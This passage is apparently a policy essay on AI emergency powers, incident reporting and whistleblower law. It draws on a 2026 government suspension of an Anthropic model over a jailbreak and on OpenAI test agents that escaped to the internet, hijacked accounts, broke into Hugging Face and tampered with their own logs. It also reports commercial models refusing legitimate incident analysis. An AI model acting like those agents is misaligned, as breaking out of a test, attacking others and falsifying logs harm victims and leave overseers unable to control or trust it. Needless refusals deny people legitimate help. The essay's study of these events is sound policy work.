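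According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the order followed a 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about it, and the letter came the next day.

The US government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. It had warned at the launch that no safeguard would stop every jailbreak. The government had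 helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the evidence, and the government may have had a better case than it revealed. But Rasser could not find out whether any third party had checked Amazon's claim.

There was no regular way to appeal the decision. Anthropic negotiated with officials in private, and Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, found no way for anyone else to question it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit on June 23, arguing that no law gave the government this power. The legal question is unsettled because export controls cover things that leave the country, while a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software.

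In late June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms resume using Mythos 5. On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards, which passed users' requests to a weaker model more often. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security problems itself.

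The government could have asked for those safeguards on June 12 and left the model running while somebody checked the jailbreak. If officials struggled to respond proportionately to a familiar risk like cyberattacks, they would probably struggle more with an unfamiliar one.

### Summer 2026: who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen two warnings before the break-in but had not grasped how serious they were. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's own report, as described in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

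| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent under test used an unauthorized message board and reached the internet | An OpenAI team, which did not understand the implications |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised another alert | On-call staff at OpenAI, who let the test continue |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, whose own monitoring caught them |
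| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public and law enforcement, but nobody knew whose agents they were |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe | OpenAI still did not know that it was responsible |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to evidence against its own agents | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI admitted responsibility | Everyone |

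The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the June 27 decision. OpenAI has accepted that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner. It is still unclear who, if anyone, heard about the problem from the team that noticed it in May.

Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its role, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told them the company often ran several tests at once and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

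In September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. OpenAI had disclosed part of this in August. But it acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

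The defenders also ran into a smaller version of the problem with the COVID tests when a precaution against a listed danger slowed their response to a new one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on Hugging Face's own computers.

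### A remedy between nothing and a shutdown

In 2020, the FDA had a clear warning from people who understood the problem, and it needed only to decide faster. At OpenAI, the warnings reached staff who either misread them or didn't stop the tests, and no regulator received them. The Commerce Department acted very fast in June, but it relied on a claim that no independent expert is known to have checked, and its remedy cut off every user.

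A regulator with no intermediate remedy will tend to do too little about weak warnings and too much about slightly stronger ones. Suppose that investigating a warning takes a week. If the danger is real, it will do 500 of damage in that time. Switching the model off prevents all of the damage but costs users 60. A partial restriction, such as blocking one kind of request, prevents four-fifths of the damage and costs users 10. If q is the chance that the warning is correct, the expected costs are

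doing nothing: 500q
partial restriction: 10 + 100q
shutdown: 60

If a regulator can only do nothing or switch the model off, it should do nothing until q reaches 12% and then switch the model off. If it can also impose the partial restriction, it should do so once q passes 2.5% and order a shutdown only above 50%. When q is 10%, the expected loss is 50 from doing nothing and 20 from the partial restriction.

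The numbers are invented, and a much larger danger would change which response is best. If the possible damage were 50,000, a shutdown would be best whenever q was above 0.5%. Someone who believed that an AI takeover was possible that week could therefore defend a shutdown on weak evidence. The evidence in June, at least as Anthropic described it, pointed to a far smaller danger.

Rasser proposes an agency built around such intermediate remedies. A narrow jailbreak might lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and a moderate increase in the risk of misuse might lead to conditions on who could have the model. The agency would normally review models for 30 days before release. For a credible and acute threat, it could do an emergency review in 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish or deliver a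 written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The company could go to court, where the government would have the burden of proof.

This design would have improved the June episode considerably. Rasser would base the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and give its leaders fixed terms to protect them from politics. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, fixed terms probably would not stop a president from dismissing the leaders. The written findings and the deadlines would be harder to avoid, because a court could enforce them no matter who ran the agency.

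### What the proposed powers would cover

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license private evaluators, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico had obtained. To suspend a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the danger would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to more than 50 people.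 Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Would a danger of an unnamed kind qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | No, however large the damage |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No, however large the damage |
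| Rasser's agency | The agency, subject to review in court | Possibly, if it counted as a security threat |

Suppose thousands of companies use the same model to run their payrolls, and an update makes it send wages to the wrong accounts. Losses pass $1 billion within a week. Neither bill would let the government suspend the model, because nobody has attacked anything or built a weapon, and the model has not escaped. Rasser's agency might be able to act, because the proposal refers to acute threats without listing them, but it would have to argue that misdirected wages were a security matter.

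Most developers would withdraw such a model themselves. The power matters when a developer disagrees about the danger or cannot afford to stop.

Anthropic's draft also bars any other federal department or official from halting a model's development, release or internal use. That would prevent a repeat of the June order, and it is understandable that Anthropic, which received that order, would want this. But it would also prevent any other federal agency from suspending the payroll model. Congress could address both problems by requiring every agency to go to the same judge and letting the judge consider any grave and imminent harm. This need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours.

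The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of powerful models to keep a way to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). These powers would have done little good during the attack at Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know at the time that it had anything to shut down.

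Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models for 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it in September. Such access is useful because nobody has to identify a danger first. However, the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so a right to pre-release access would not have covered it.

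Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the senators negotiating over a duty of care have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test a developer's products and ask the developer to prove that it is taking reasonable precautions. This power would suit unfamiliar dangers better, because an official with a puzzling report could investigate before deciding whether to restrict anything.

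None of these emergency powers fits emotional dependence on a chatbot, because it develops too slowly to count as imminent. A supervisor could deal with it through ordinary orders if someone reported it.

### What developers have to report

Incident reporting is meant to alert governments to dangers that only the developer can see. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. The Hugging Face break-in probably fell outside that definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

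Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet, since the break-in injured nobody and cost relatively little.

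In July they were also unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. In late August the outside investigators reported that agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions, which removed much of that doubt. By then a California emergency official had told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Under this kind of definition, an official may need the results of an investigation to know whether the company had to report anything.

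The investigators, METR and Redwood Research, needed OpenAI's consent. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem, and their work did not cover May, when staff saw the first warning. A regulator with the power to demand records could have asked about all of these.

Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Such events could include surprising behavior, a security failure, or a new ability in a field such as biology. The requirement would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Officials could update the categories of reportable events as they learned more, and investigate when a short report was not enough.

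OpenAI has asked Congress for a similar but simpler rule requiring written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. That rule would have applied in late May, six weeks before the break-in, without anyone having to predict an attack on Hugging Face. It would not cover emotional dependence, which would need a separate duty to report serious harm to users. The company has also asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

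A broad reporting duty might lead developers to overwhelm officials with trivial reports, or to investigate less so that they had less to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize minor reports and submit them periodically. Aviation has used a version of this since 1976. Pilots and controllers can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. An AI scheme could offer similar protection for honest mistakes without excusing a company that ignored repeated warnings.

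The reports also have to reach someone who can use them. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict sharing what developers disclose about their internal use of models. These restrictions could keep a state office from passing on a warning that the federal government needs.

### Employees and other outsiders

A company can report only what its managers know and are willing to admit. Employees may notice a danger sooner, as Ranbaxy's whistleblower did, and victims and independent researchers may see what the company has missed. In California, *SB 53* lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face could have filed such a report in July, but the same narrow definition would have applied, and Hugging Face did not yet know that a frontier developer was involved.

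Many whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. These laws are of limited use against an unanticipated risk, since there may be no law to break. SB 53 goes somewhat further by protecting employees responsible for safety who reasonably believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if it has broken no rule. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns and give the employee monthly updates on their response. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. An employee who found that thousands of users had become dependent on a chatbot would not qualify under that provision.

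The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover that employee more easily. It would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it does not specify what kind of harm the danger must involve.

Without a trusted channel, employees may stay silent or go straight to the public. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning got a lot of attention but identified no specific fault that an inspector could check. An employee who had seen OpenAI's alert on June 27 could have told an inspector the date, the system involved and which log to read.

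Legal protection for whistleblowers does not ensure that anyone will deal with their warnings promptly, as the Ranbaxy case showed. An AI law could require the regulator to assign each credible warning to a named official, who would have to decide within a few days whether to demand records or close the case, and explain the decision in writing.
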